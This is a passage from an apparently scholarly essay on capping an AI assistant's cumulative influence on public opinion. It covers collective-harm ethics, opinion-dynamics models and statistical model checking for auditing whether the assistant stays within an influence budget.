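McMahan agrees with Parfit's verdict but thinks both explanations need changing. He imagines that each shock is just perceptible and that the torturers have different victims, so a million people each feel one tiny pain. Each torturer causes as much pain in total as before, yet the act seems less wrong. He concludes that the wrongness depends partly on the total harm each victim suffers, whether the other contributions come from collaborators or from insect bites. By that reasoning, a developer whose assistant leans the same way as its rivals' can't excuse itself by pointing out that they never coordinated.

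*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) gives a leading reply to the no-difference argument. In many cases, most acts have no effect and one act triggers the whole harm. For example, a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 places a new order after every 25th purchase. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is the same as if each purchase caused one chicken to suffer. In general, if n acts together trigger a harm B, each has an expected harm of B/n. A referendum also has such a trigger, because one vote can decide it.

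Some people doubt that the expected harm is that high. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Mark Budolfson argues that buffers in a supply chain can make a buyer unusually confident of being far from any trigger. Similarly, if polls show 70 per cent support for the road charge, an exchange that nudges one voter has almost no chance of changing the result.

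Kagan denies that acts can cause harm together when no single act makes a difference. A victim who reports no pain with no shocks and agony with a thousand must change their report somewhere in between. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, doesn't rely on such reports. Suppose a fair lottery sets a machine to a discomfort level from 0 to 999, and someone raises whatever level comes up by one. If no single step made the victim worse off, this would be harmless. But the possible levels now run from 1 to 1,000, so a chance of no discomfort has been replaced with an equal chance of horrible discomfort, which is clearly worse. The steps therefore can't all be harmless.

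Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, accepts that people can have other reasons to act, such as expressing solidarity or taking part in a group effort. But she argues that these reasons alone can't solve the problem, and that a solution must also show that the single act isn't superfluous to the outcome. She uses Kagan's distinction between the quantity that people add to, such as greenhouse gas, and the harm that eventually matters. For the road charge, the quantity is the average opinion, and the harm might be a distorted referendum. Shifting one person's opinion by 0.0002 certainly changes the average, but it is disputed whether the shift helps to cause the harm.

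A developer's position is easier to judge than a single shopper's, because the developer chooses one model for every exchange. The developer is like one person holding all the buttons, and could remove the entire shift by correcting the model. One exchange with a push of 0.0002 doesn't breach a limit of 0.02 on the average, but releasing the model can. Kagan also rejects the idea that each act is responsible for an equal share of the total harm, so the figure of 0.0002 is best understood as a rule for designing the assistant. Unlike a shock, a small change of opinion isn't bad in itself, so justifying the rule requires showing that the collective effect is harmful.

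### When pushes do not add

If people ignore views that differ from their own by more than a confidence bound, a tiny push can bring two people within range of each other and have an effect many times its size. A budget derived by dividing δ/λ among users and exchanges does not protect against this.

A smaller push is not always safer. In simulations from *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), showing users more recommendations generally sped up polarization, but very large numbers sometimes produced less polarization than moderate ones. The paper suggests that the extra recommendations may have brought people with different opinions into contact. In *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025), rival influencers try to move a network towards their own positions. One influencer's gains rose with its budget up to 0.1, then fell at larger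 budgets. A regulator who approves a maximum push should therefore check smaller pushes too.

The same answer can also push users by very different amounts. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) models a recommendation whose influence follows a bell-shaped curve, falling as its distance from the user's opinion grows. If the curve has a width of 0.2, a recommendation 0.2 away from the user's opinion pushes about 18 times as hard as one 0.6 away. An auditor who tested only committed opponents would greatly underestimate the push on users closer to the assistant's position.

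As a precaution, a regulator could look for the most damaging way to distribute the pushes that a proposed cap allows. *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (2026) studies how a planner with a limited budget for advertising and outreach can bring a population close to a target opinion. The regulator could use similar calculations, although the planner's budget pays for persuasion, whereas an influence budget protects the public.

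### Several assistants and one limit

If each person uses only one assistant, a weekly cap of 0.004 per user works for any number of developers. A person who uses three could receive 0.012 a week and shift by 0.06. The developers would have to divide the 0.004 among themselves, but none of them knows which other assistants the person uses, and sharing that information would invade the person's privacy.

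A cap per exchange avoids the problem, because 20 exchanges at 0.0002 add up to 0.004 whichever assistants provide them. However, it assumes a fixed number of exchanges. If people began having 40 a week, the possible shift would double to 0.04 even if every developer complied. The regulator would have to monitor total use and tighten the cap as use grew.

Users could also set their own budgets. In the model by Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, a user who cuts back after each large drift in opinion eventually almost stops following recommendations, if the recommendations and other people's opinions are far enough from the user's starting view. This works only if users can tell how far their opinions have moved, which seems unlikely when each push is 0.0002.

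### Corrections that exceed the budget

A budget that limits small pushes in a common direction also limits how much an assistant can correct a common mistake. Suppose a false rumour about the cost of the road charge lowers average support by 0.10, and the assistant tells everyone the true price. If people keep returning to the opinions they formed from the rumour, a budget of 0.004 a week with λ = 0.2 lets the assistant reverse only 0.02 of that drop. Parfit's argument covers small benefits like these corrections as well as small harms. In his example, a thousand people can each add a pint of water to a cart that serves a thousand thirsty men. No single pint makes a noticeable difference to any of the men, but together the pints relieve great suffering.

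Using the same assistant without its bias as the baseline solves this in principle, because the correction then uses none of the budget. But if the rumour spread a week before the vote, the regulator would have to decide within days what an unbiased answer contains.

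## Guarantees that hold across several families of models

The weekly cap of 0.004 comes from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and nobody knows whether people change their minds as that model describes. According to *Linking theory and empirics* (2021), models of social influence are numerous and extremely difficult to classify. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) reviews three main approaches, and *An agent based force vector model of social influence* (2021) reports that these can lead to consensus, several separate clusters or two extreme camps. A regulator who picks one model needs to know which guarantees would still hold if that model were wrong.

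### Uncertain numbers and uncertain rules

Some of the uncertainty is about parameter values within one model family. Based on the ten-month follow-up of persuasive conversations, the long-run ceiling could be from 13 to 32 times the weekly push. A cautious regulator would use 32, which limits the push to about 0.0006 a week if the average opinion may move by at most 0.02. Surveying more people would narrow the range.

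Adding more participants to a study may not show which family of models is correct. Suppose everyone in a study talks only to people whose opinions are within 0.15 of their own. A Friedkin–Johnsen model then makes the same predictions as a version in which people ignore anyone whose opinion is more than 0.2 from their own. The two models differ only when someone encounters an opinion beyond that 0.2 limit, which never happens in this study.

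Uncertain numbers can still change the kind of outcome a model predicts. *Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks* (Mudekereza, 2025) keeps DeGroot's rule but lets the network change at random. These changes can help members of a sparse network agree, but can cause lasting disagreement in a well-connected one. Gadducci and colleagues' model handles incomplete data by replacing exact opinions and weights with constraints, so a modeler can record what is known without inventing numbers for the rest.

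### Three properties, family by family

One possible guarantee is that opinions stay within the range of people's starting opinions and the opinions of their sources. Every averaging rule meets it, because an average lies between the lowest and highest numbers that go into it. The guarantee still holds with a confidence bound, which only changes whose opinions are averaged. Repulsion breaks it, as when people at 0.2 and 0.9 move to 0.13 and 0.97. Reinforcement also breaks it. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (Chuang and Rogers, 2023) describes reinforcement as a separate force, under which hearing a favourable view makes people more favourable even if they already hold a stronger one. For example, if two people at 0.60 and 0.70 each add half of the other's distance from 0.5, they move to 0.70 and 0.75, and 0.75 is outside their starting range.

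The range property places no limit on later opinions in a city where one resident starts at 0 and another at 1.

A more useful guarantee is that a small push has a proportionally small effect. This means that, for some fixed number K, a weekly push of at most δ never changes anyone's long-run opinion by more than Kδ. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, K is 1/λ. *Continuous-time Opinion Dynamics on Multiple Interdependent Topics* (2018) uses a similar result for people who update continuously. If the system is stable, a constant input u leads to settled opinions of F⁻¹u, where F is a fixed matrix, so doubling the input doubles its effect. The plain DeGroot model has no such K because a constant push builds up forever. Models with confidence bounds don't have one either, because a tiny push can bring two people within range of each other.

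The third property is that an upward push never lowers anyone's opinion. It holds in averaging models with fixed weights because no weight is negative. It fails with a confidence bound of 0.2, which means people ignore opinions more than 0.2 away from their own. Someone at 0.40 who averages with a friend at 0.59 moves up to 0.495. But if an assistant has already pushed the friend to 0.61, that person stays at 0.40, which is 0.095 lower than without the push.

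| Model family | Opinions stay in range | Effect at most proportional to the push | An upward push lowers nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, λ above zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted median, with weight λ on starting opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bounded confidence | Yes | No | No |
| Biased assimilation | No | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement | No | No | Yes |
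| Repulsion | No | No | No |

The last column assumes a single question. If opinions on two questions are linked, a driver who comes to support the road charge may become less keen on a new ring road.

### Guarantees from the structure of a rule

Instead of checking models one at a time, a mathematician can assume only a few features of the update rule and prove the guarantee for every rule that has them. Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani (2020), in *Robust Opinion Aggregation and its Dynamics*, study rules with three such features:

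- If everyone holds the same opinion, nobody moves.
- Raising some people's opinions never lowers anyone's next opinion (monotonicity).
- Raising all opinions by the same amount raises every next opinion by that amount (translation invariance).

DeGroot's rule has all three, and so do rules that give extra or reduced weight to extreme opinions.

Monotonicity and translation invariance are enough to recover the ceiling δ/λ. Suppose nobody in a population that uses an assistant is more than s above their counterpart in an identical population that doesn't. By monotonicity, their next opinions are no higher than if everyone were exactly s above, and by translation invariance, that uniform shift would raise everyone's next opinion by s. If people also give weight λ to their starting opinions and the assistant adds at most δ, the ceiling follows as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The same argument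 works for downward pushes.

The cap of 0.004 therefore works for a much wider class of models than Friedkin–Johnsen, including the weighted median, provided that λ is at least 0.2. But the push has to be small to begin with, and an assistant that supplies the median opinion can push the driver by 0.30 in one step.

This class of rules allows both agreement and division. *Dynamic Opinion Aggregation*, a later version of the work by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, shows that people who ignore some of their neighbours' opinions may disagree permanently. A regulator can therefore limit the assistant's effect without first determining whether people in the city will agree.

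The ceiling exists because attachment to starting opinions makes the rule a contraction. Under the same outside influences, the distance between any two possible sets of opinions shrinks by at least a fixed fraction, here λ, at every step. *Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology* (2017) gives the general result that when a system contracts in a convex region, all its paths in that region converge exponentially fast to a single path. The effect of a temporary disturbance therefore fades.

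Contraction can disappear when a parameter crosses a threshold. *Contraction and $k$-contraction in Lurie systems with applications to networked systems* (2022) examines a model in which a parameter u sets how much attention people pay to one another. In a three-person example, the model stops being a contraction at u = 1/(1 + √2), or about 0.41. A regulator who relied on contraction there would have to show that u stayed below that value.

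Bounded-confidence models are outside the class because they violate monotonicity. Researchers could test for monotonicity without knowing the whole update rule by showing people more or less favourable versions of a friend's view and checking whether the more favourable version ever makes anyone less favourable.

### Granular DeGroot dynamics

In the plain DeGroot model, one source with a fixed opinion eventually brings everyone to that opinion, but a small change to the update rule can remove this apparently basic weakness. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of their paper on bots, restricts opinions to multiples of 1/m. Everyone rounds the opinions they hear to the nearest multiple, averages them and rounds the result, breaking ties in favour of their current opinion.

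Suppose the driver, her brother and his colleague have all agreed on 0.60, and the driver gives a weight of 0.01 to an assistant fixed at 0.8. Her new average is 0.602. With m = 100, she rounds this back to 0.60 and nobody's opinion changes. With m = 1,000, all three opinions rise to about 0.65 and stop.

The main theorem, about learning a true value, assumes that people start at the truth plus independent, bounded errors that average zero, and that they all update at once. Each person has at most a fixed number of contacts, and the number of people within r steps of anyone must grow more slowly than exp(r^a) for every positive a. Adversaries can change their opinions in any way within fixed limits. For any margin of error and any probability of failure, there is then an m and a distance R such that, in any large enough network of this kind, everyone with no adversary within R steps ends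 within the margin of the truth, except with at most that probability.

The proof works because rounding makes opinions eventually stop changing. Each change of opinion reduces a measure of local disagreement by at least a minimum amount, so each person can change opinion only a limited number of times. False opinions can therefore spread only for a limited time and over a limited distance. A larger m makes the group more accurate but also lets an adversary's influence spread further.

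Like the earlier version, the theorem doesn't protect people close to the adversary, such as an assistant's own users. Amir and colleagues also say that their results don't apply to small-world networks, in which a few steps connect almost everybody. The theorem shows only that a suitable m exists, but a regulator can't choose m, because it depends on how finely people actually distinguish opinions.

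The protection against small distortions is more relevant to an assistant that summarizes or edits what other people say. In the plain model, a single person who slightly misperceives their neighbours' opinions can move the whole group to any other opinion. Under the granular rule, misperceptions smaller than 1/(2m) disappear in the first rounding, even if everybody has them. With m = 100, an assistant could make every message sound more favourable by less than 0.005 without any effect.

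But this depends on exact rounding. If the driver's average of 0.602 varied at random by up to 0.005 in either direction, she would round it to 0.61 a fifth of the time and to 0.60 otherwise. Her opinion would then rise by 0.002 on average, just as it would without rounding.

### The worst case over a list of models

If no structural assumption seems safe, a regulator can list the models that seem plausible and set the limit using whichever gives the worst result. For example, suppose a user has an opinion of 0.40 and a neighbour who never consults the assistant has an opinion of 0.605. Both have λ = 0.2, and the assistant pushes the user's opinion up by δ every week. The regulator requires that neither person end more than 0.02 from where they would have been without the assistant.

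In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the user and the neighbour each divide their remaining weight equally between the two current opinions. A push of δ then shifts the user's opinion by 3δ and the neighbour's by 2δ, so the push can be at most 0.0067 under the limit.

If they follow the same rule but ignore each other when they are more than 0.2 apart, the user at first listens to nobody and rises towards 0.40 + 5δ. If δ is at most 0.001, the two never come within range, and the user shifts by at most 0.005. If δ is slightly larger, they start to listen to each other and settle at about 0.485 and 0.525. The user rises by 0.085 and the neighbour falls by 0.080, both about four times the limit. Capping δ at 0.001 is safe in both models, but this is less than a sixth of what the Friedkin–Johnsen model alone would allow.

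Uncertainty about ε makes this much worse. If ε could be anything between 0.1 and 0.3, no positive cap is safe, because any push, however small, brings the two within range for some ε just below 0.205. The regulator could accept a small risk. If every value between 0.1 and 0.3 is equally likely, a push of δ brings them together with probability 25δ, so accepting a 5 per cent risk allows a push of 0.002. But someone would have to justify treating those values as equally likely.

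The list of rules may also leave out the true one. *Beyond Contagion* (2015) found both attraction and repulsion in one data set on how people's personality states changed with their social contacts. If opinions behave similarly, a population could follow a mixture of rules, and checking each rule separately wouldn't cover the mixture.

### Reporting where models disagree

A third method is to run a varied collection of models, called an ensemble, and publish all the results. With a push of 0.002, the user in the example shifts by 0.006 in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, by 0.088 if people ignore views more than 0.2 away, and by 0.010 if they ignore views more than 0.15 away. The average shift is about 0.035, which matches none of the results, so reporting only the average would be misleading.

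The disagreement is more informative because it shows what to measure next. Here, the prediction depends mainly on whether people whose opinions differ by about 0.2 still influence each other, which an experiment could test. Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence than it looks, since many models are variants of the same averaging rule and might agree because they share a mistake.

### Writing many models in one form

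Models are easier to compare when they share a form. Chuang and Rogers specify a model by how people choose whom to listen to, what the speakers say, and how the listeners respond. The response can combine reinforcement with attraction, repulsion and a bias towards similar views. Earlier, *Communication regimes in opinion dynamics* (Urbig and Lorenz, 2004) combined the Deffuant–Weisbuch and Hegselmann–Krause models by varying how many people communicate at once and how much weight people give their own opinions.

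*Unified Opinion Dynamic Modeling as Concurrent Set Relations in Rewriting Logic* (Olarte, Ramírez and colleagues, 2024) separates the update rule from the choice of which influences act at each step. Using all of them gives DeGroot's model, while using one at a time gives a gossip model, in which people influence one another in pairs. The choice affects the result of even a single step. In the paper's example about vaccine safety, one person's opinion is 0.89 and another's is 0.15. The first person gives a weight of 0.4 to their own opinion and 0.6 to the other person's. If both influences act, the first person's opinion moves to about 0.45. If only the other person's influence acts, it moves to 0.15.

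Writing models in a common form can also let one proof cover many of them. Gadducci and colleagues use an update rule that multiplies each pull towards another person by a factor β, which may depend on both people's opinions. The rule is DeGroot's when β = 1, and it represents confirmation bias when β is 1 minus the difference between the two opinions. Whenever β is between 0 and 1, the new opinion is still a weighted average of current ones, so opinions stay within their range. Negative values of β would add repulsion, and the proof would fail.

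But a form that includes every model guarantees almost nothing without restrictions, and those restrictions need evidence. Chuang and Rogers note that researchers have rarely tested the exact formulas against data. Putting two rules into the same program also doesn't make them equally plausible.

### When only a limit on exposure is left

The main objection to this approach is that a guarantee valid in every plausible model may be too loose to be useful. If the list includes repulsion, thresholds and every possible value of λ and ε, the only remaining guarantee is that opinions stay between 0 and 1. The assistant can then shift the average opinion by at most the share of people it reaches, directly or through others. Guaranteeing a shift of no more than 0.02 would require limiting that reach to 2 per cent of the city. A regulator could set this limit without any opinion model, much as Prat's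 worst-case bound on media power uses only attention shares. And in a well-connected city, an assistant with only a few users could indirectly reach nearly everyone.

This is a strong objection to absolute limits, but loose bounds can still help a developer choose between designs. Suppose one version of an assistant pushes every user up by 0.002 a week and another by 0.001. If λ is between 0.03 and 0.08, the first version shifts the average by 0.025 to 0.067 and the second by 0.013 to 0.033. The ranges overlap, but λ is the same for both versions because they would face the same population, so the second always has half the effect of the first. Under any monotone rule, the version with the smaller upward push never leaves anyone higher than the other version would.

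The developer has to run both designs in each model, because a design with a lower upper bound could still have the larger effect. In models with confidence bounds, the gentler design will sometimes do worse, and those cases need a closer look. The ranking can also depend on which property is measured. A version with a common lean may move the average opinion more, while one that exaggerates users' views may polarize them more.

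A regulator could turn such comparisons into a rule that no new version may have a larger collective effect than the current one in any listed model. This would keep the effect from gradually getting worse, even if nobody knew its true size. But it would also let a harmful assistant stay just as harmful, so the first version would still need an absolute limit.

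## Statistical model checking of simulated populations

Comparing two versions of an assistant in every plausible model requires working out what each model predicts. Algebra is enough for the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but small changes to a simple rule can make a model's predictions too hard to derive this way. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (Aranda, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) changes the DeGroot model so that people stay silent when too few of their contacts hold similar views. Consensus is then no longer guaranteed in connected, aperiodic networks. If people also remember what silent contacts last said, even a group in which everyone listens to everyone can fail to agree.

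### Why a complete search fails

An engineer can check a lift by searching every state it can reach. This is impractical for a simulated village of 100 people who are each for or against a road charge, because the village has 2^100 possible states, or more than 10^30. Listing them at a billion states a second would take about 40 trillion years.

A better method might avoid the list, but *Convergence of Opinion Diffusion is PSPACE-complete* (Chistikov, Lisowski and colleagues, 2019) shows that such methods have limits. In its model, everyone holds one of two opinions and everyone updates at once, switching if more than half of the people who influence them disagree. Some groups never settle. For example, if four people all influence one another and split two against two, each has one contact who agrees and two who disagree, so all four switch at every step.

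The paper proves that deciding whether a network ever settles from given starting opinions is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with input size. Computer scientists generally believe that no method solves such problems efficiently. The proof constructs a network that runs a computer program. Pairs of people who disagree store the program's data, while an evenly split group keeps switching opinions as long as the program runs. If the program halts, one of the pairs comes to agree, which eventually tips the split group and brings everyone to the same opinion. Predicting whether the network settles is therefore as hard as predicting whether the program halts.

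This is a worst-case result about the indefinite future, and Chistikov and colleagues leave open how hard the question is for random networks. A limit that covers 60 months avoids the difficulty if the model has no chance events, because a computer can simulate all 60 months.

Chance events create a different problem, because one starting point can lead to a huge number of histories. Olarte and colleagues study an example with six people and 12 influences among them. If any combination of one or more influences can act at each step, a state has up to 4,095 possible successors, and three steps allow about 69 billion histories. They found a complete search infeasible even for this small group.

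### Estimating a probability from independent runs

Statistical model checking examines a random sample of histories instead of all of them. It can test, for example, the limit on homogenization defined earlier, which requires at least a 95 per cent chance that the variance of opinions stays at or above 80 per cent of its baseline for 60 months.

The analyst first writes the property as a test that a program can apply to one simulated history. The program then draws the chance events, simulates the city with and without the assistant, and marks the run 1 if the variance passes the test in every month and 0 if it doesn't. If the variance fails in month 7, the program can stop, because later months can't change the mark. Each run uses fresh random numbers, so the runs are independent. The share of runs marked 1 is the estimated probability.

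A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the error. After n runs, the chance that the estimate is wrong by more than d is at most 2e^(−2nd²). To keep this chance below α, the analyst needs

n ≥ ln(2/α)/(2d²).

For an error of d = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this gives 18,445 runs. Halving d quadruples the number to 73,778, while reducing α to 0.001 only about doubles it, to 38,005.

The formula for the number of runs doesn't include population size, so a city of a million needs no more runs than a village, though each run takes longer. Aranda and colleagues simulated more than two million people, so city-scale runs are practical when the update rule is simple.

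The bound holds for any true probability, so it requires more runs than necessary when the probability is close to 0 or 1. If the probability is 0.95, about 1,825 runs are usually enough for the same accuracy. The analyst doesn't know the probability in advance, but can monitor the results and stop once the estimate is precise enough.

Olarte and colleagues apply this method to their six people, whose initial opinions on whether vaccines are safe range from 0 to 0.92. They write the model in Maude, a language that describes a system through rules for rewriting one state into another. In the gossip version, all 12 influences are equally likely to act next. At a 95 per cent confidence level, the estimated probability that the six reach consensus is 0.348 within 20 communications and 0.587 within 30. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, but estimating 0.587 to within 0.01 at that confidence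 level takes about 9,300.

The results depend on who talks to whom. When any combination of influences can act, the estimated probability of consensus within 300 communications is 0.901 if all combinations are equally likely. It rises to 0.987 if combinations that bring together people with distant opinions are more likely, and to 1.0 if the likelihood increases with the variance of their opinions. A regulator would therefore need data on contacts between people who disagree before relying on such an estimate.

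The probability of consensus also doesn't show which opinion people agree on. A search in Maude for individual histories that end in consensus found one in which the group agreed at about 0 and another at about 0.15. Under DeGroot's rule, the same people agree at about 0.48. A regulator could use this kind of search to look for a history that breaches a limit, though finding one doesn't show how likely it is.

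### Stopping early with Wald's test

Deciding whether a probability reaches 0.95 often takes fewer runs than estimating it. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for such decisions. The regulator chooses a value on each side of the threshold, such as 0.94 and 0.96, and an acceptable chance of error, such as 5 per cent in each direction. After every run, the test compares how likely the results so far would be under each value.

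The analyst keeps a score that starts at zero. A run that breaches the limit adds ln(0.06/0.04), or about 0.405, and a run that satisfies it subtracts ln(0.96/0.94), or about 0.021. The assistant fails once the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and passes once it falls to −2.94. It can fail after as few as eight runs, if all of them breach the limit, but it needs at least 140 runs to pass.

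| True probability of satisfying the property | Average number of runs, roughly | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 175 | Almost always a pass |
| 0.96 | 660 | A pass about 95 per cent of the time |
| 0.95 | 1,000 | Either |
| 0.94 | 580 | A fail about 95 per cent of the time |
| 0.90 | 140 | Almost always a fail |

A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 1,270 runs. Wald's test saves the most runs when the assistant is clearly within the limit or clearly outside it. In close cases, it can by chance need more runs than the fixed test.

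An analyst who instead repeated an ordinary test after every run, and stopped at the first favourable result, would be wrong far more often than the stated 5 per cent of the time. Wald's limits on the score account for repeated checks, but they don't prevent a developer from restarting the test. An assistant with a true probability of 0.94 passes about one time in 20, so a developer who ran the test 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass. The auditor should therefore choose the random numbers or insist on seeing every attempt.

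### MultiVeStA

MultiVeStA is a program that automates such sampling for existing simulators. The simulator only has to accept three commands, to reset with a new random seed, advance one step, and report a quantity such as the average opinion. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, Giachini and colleagues, 2021) explains that MultiVeStA keeps adding runs until the confidence interval is as narrow as the user requested. The program can also test whether two versions of a model differ at each time step, which would help a developer compare two versions of an assistant. An outside auditor could use it on a developer's simulator without access to the code, but would then have to trust the developer's description of the simulator's rules.

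Choosing the number of runs by habit often produces unreliable results. Vandin and colleagues cite a review of 55 agent-based models, which simulate individual decision-makers, in management research. Most fell short of acceptable statistical quality, mainly because the researchers had run too few simulations. In *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model*, Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026) used MultiVeStA on a detailed model of an economy. They needed between about 1,450 and 14,000 runs on average to reach the precision they wanted, depending on the experiment and the quantity measured. Exploratory studies often use 50 or 100. With 100 runs, an estimate of 0.95 has a margin of error of about 0.04, which is too wide to determine whether a model meets a threshold of 0.95.

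More runs don't correct every mistake. Vandin and colleagues re-examined a model of a prediction market and found an error in the original estimate of how long it took to settle. The original long-run averages included the period before it settled, which led to wrong conclusions about the traders' wealth and how many of them survived. Computing time is easier to reduce, since independent runs can be done at the same time. Using 20 processor cores cut the analysis of one large economic model from 15 days to about 16 hours.

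### Simulated people who consult a language model

Researchers could also let a language model make decisions for the simulated people. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues tested this in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (July 2026), using Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In this model, agents from two groups live on a grid, and those with too few neighbours from their own group move to a random empty cell. The grid had 400 cells, about 320 of them occupied, and an agent was satisfied if at least 70 per cent of its neighbours belonged to its group.

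One agent used a language model for part of its decision. The other agents compared group labels, but this one received a sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". The researchers told the language model to like only blue or only red and to count the similar neighbours. Ordinary code then used the count to decide whether the agent should move.

The researchers first tried four sizes of the model Qwen3.5 on simple versions of the task. The two smallest sometimes misclassified a sentence, made too few counts or got stuck, while the two larger ones passed every check. In the full simulation, MultiVeStA needed only 20 runs of each version, with and without the language model, to estimate the share of happy agents at each of 60 steps with intervals no wider than 0.1. The share rose from about 0.65 to about 1.0 in both versions, and the tests showed no significant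 difference between them. But the 20 runs took about 2 seconds with the original rule and 8,917 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours, with the language model.

Blando and colleagues conclude that the language model does not change the dynamics, but their experiment was unlikely to detect a change. One agent in 320 can directly alter the share of happy agents by only about 0.003, far less than the width of the intervals. And if the language model classified every neighbour correctly, it would reproduce the original rule exactly. Twenty runs would also be too few to show that a property holds with a probability of at least 0.95. Even if all 20 satisfied the property, the analyst could be 95 per cent confident only that its probability was above 0.86.

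The long running time is the clearer finding. Each call to the language model took about 7.3 seconds. If all 320 agents made one call per step, one after another, a single run would take about 40 hours and 18,445 runs would take about 83 years. Faster models and parallel computing would shorten this considerably. Researchers could also measure a language model's behaviour once, fit a simple rule to it, and simulate the rule, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with edited posts. The runs are then fast, but the results depend on how well the rule fits.

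### Results for any number of people

Each set of runs covers only one population size, so a property that holds for 100,000 simulated residents might fail for a million. Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for every size.

Model checking is easier when people are interchangeable, because a count can replace a list of individuals. A million identical people with two possible opinions have 2^1,000,000 states, but the number in favour can take only 1,000,001 values. *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) tracks only the share of agents in each state. The agents are robots that must agree on one of two sites, and each repeatedly adopts the majority opinion in a random neighbourhood. If a share q of the robots favours a site, the chance that a neighbourhood of three has a majority for it is 3q² − 2q³. A share of 0.60 therefore becomes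 0.648 and then 0.716, whether the swarm has ten thousand robots or ten million. Rounding the shares to a fixed list of values gives a model small enough to search completely.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that a property of this small model also holds in every swarm much larger than a neighbourhood. If the property fails in the small model, it fails in at least one such swarm. They then checked a voting rule with neighbourhoods of 25 and concluded that the robots always end up agreeing on the better site. Building and checking the model took about 5 seconds.

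No algorithm can solve this kind of problem for all systems, so the method relies on restrictions. It requires the robots to be identical and to meet at random, whereas people differ in stubbornness and keep talking to the same friends. The calculation also follows only the swarm's average behaviour, without chance fluctuations, so it can't check whether a property holds with probability 0.95. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) presents an earlier technique that works for any number of agents and seems best suited to systems with identical participants, such as auctions.

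### Rare events and unknown parameters

Sampling is inefficient for very rare events. If n runs contain no breach, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a breach is below about 3/n. Showing that the chance is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a breach.

A program that stops once its confidence interval is narrow can also stop too early. If each run has a 5 per cent chance of a breach, 30 runs will all pass about 21 per cent of the time. An interval based on the variance of 30 passes has zero width, so the program could stop and report that the probability of passing is 1.

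Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making the rare event more common and correcting for this afterwards. For example, if two camps split permanently only after a meeting that happens in one run in a million, the analyst can make that meeting happen in one run in a hundred and count each resulting breach as 1/10,000 of a breach. But the analyst has to know beforehand which events lead to a breach.

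Every run also needs values for parameters that nobody has measured well. Suppose an assistant pushes everyone's opinion by 0.001 a week and the average is allowed to move by at most 0.02. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the assistant complies if λ is at least 0.05. If an analyst draws λ at random between 0.03 and 0.08 for each run, about 60 per cent of runs will comply. But λ has one value in the real city, so the 60 per cent reflects the analyst's uncertainty about λ, not how often the assistant would comply there.

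Checking each value separately avoids this confusion but takes more runs. For 20 values of λ with an overall 5 per cent chance of error, the sample-size bound requires about 33,400 runs per value, or nearly 670,000 in total.

Data on real opinions could rule out some parameter values. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (Xing, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking which versions of the model could have produced a series of yes-or-no answers. The method tests a finite list of rounded values for stubbornness and starting opinions. If no rounded version comes close enough to the answers, no exact version fits them, but a close match shows only that an exact version might fit. The method requires a good estimate of who influences whom.

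### What the confidence level refers to

The main limitation is that the confidence level applies to the simulator, not to society. In a simulated city that follows the Friedkin–Johnsen model with λ = 0.2, an assistant that keeps to the weekly cap of 0.004 passes every run. The same assistant could still breach the limit in a real city whose residents were less stubborn, and more runs of the simulator would not reveal the error.

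A less realistic simulator can produce a more certain result. If a modeler leaves out all chance events, every run is identical, so a single run gives the model's result with no sampling error.

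## Whether the models describe real opinion change

To test whether a simulator's rules resemble how people change their minds, researchers need experiments in which they control what participants hear and record how their opinions change. The evidence from these experiments is good for the general idea that people move towards the views they hear. It is weaker for any exact update rule, and most of it comes from short sessions in small groups.

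### Experiments on people

The main alternative to averaging is Bayesian learning, in which people weigh evidence by how informative it is and avoid counting any of it twice. Suppose a bag holds five balls of one colour and two of another, and people have to guess whether most are blue or yellow. A woman draws a yellow ball. Her brother draws a blue ball and guesses blue, and his colleague copies him without drawing. If she knows this and uses Bayesian reasoning, she counts one draw for each colour and considers a blue or yellow majority equally likely. If she instead follows the majority of guesses, she counts two for blue against her own for yellow and switches to blue.

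The economists Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri ran games of this kind for *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020). Participants in networks of seven each received a private clue about which of two possibilities was true. They guessed, saw their contacts' guesses, and guessed again over several rounds. The researchers assumed that each person either was a Bayesian or followed the majority of the guesses they had seen, a yes-or-no version of DeGroot's rule. They estimated that Bayesians made up about 10 per cent of the 665 participants from Indian villages and about 50 per cent of the 350 students in Mexico. The rule that best describes people's behaviour therefore differs between populations. The game had a correct answer and participants had no long-held view to defend, so it provides little evidence about stubbornness on a question such as the road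 charge.

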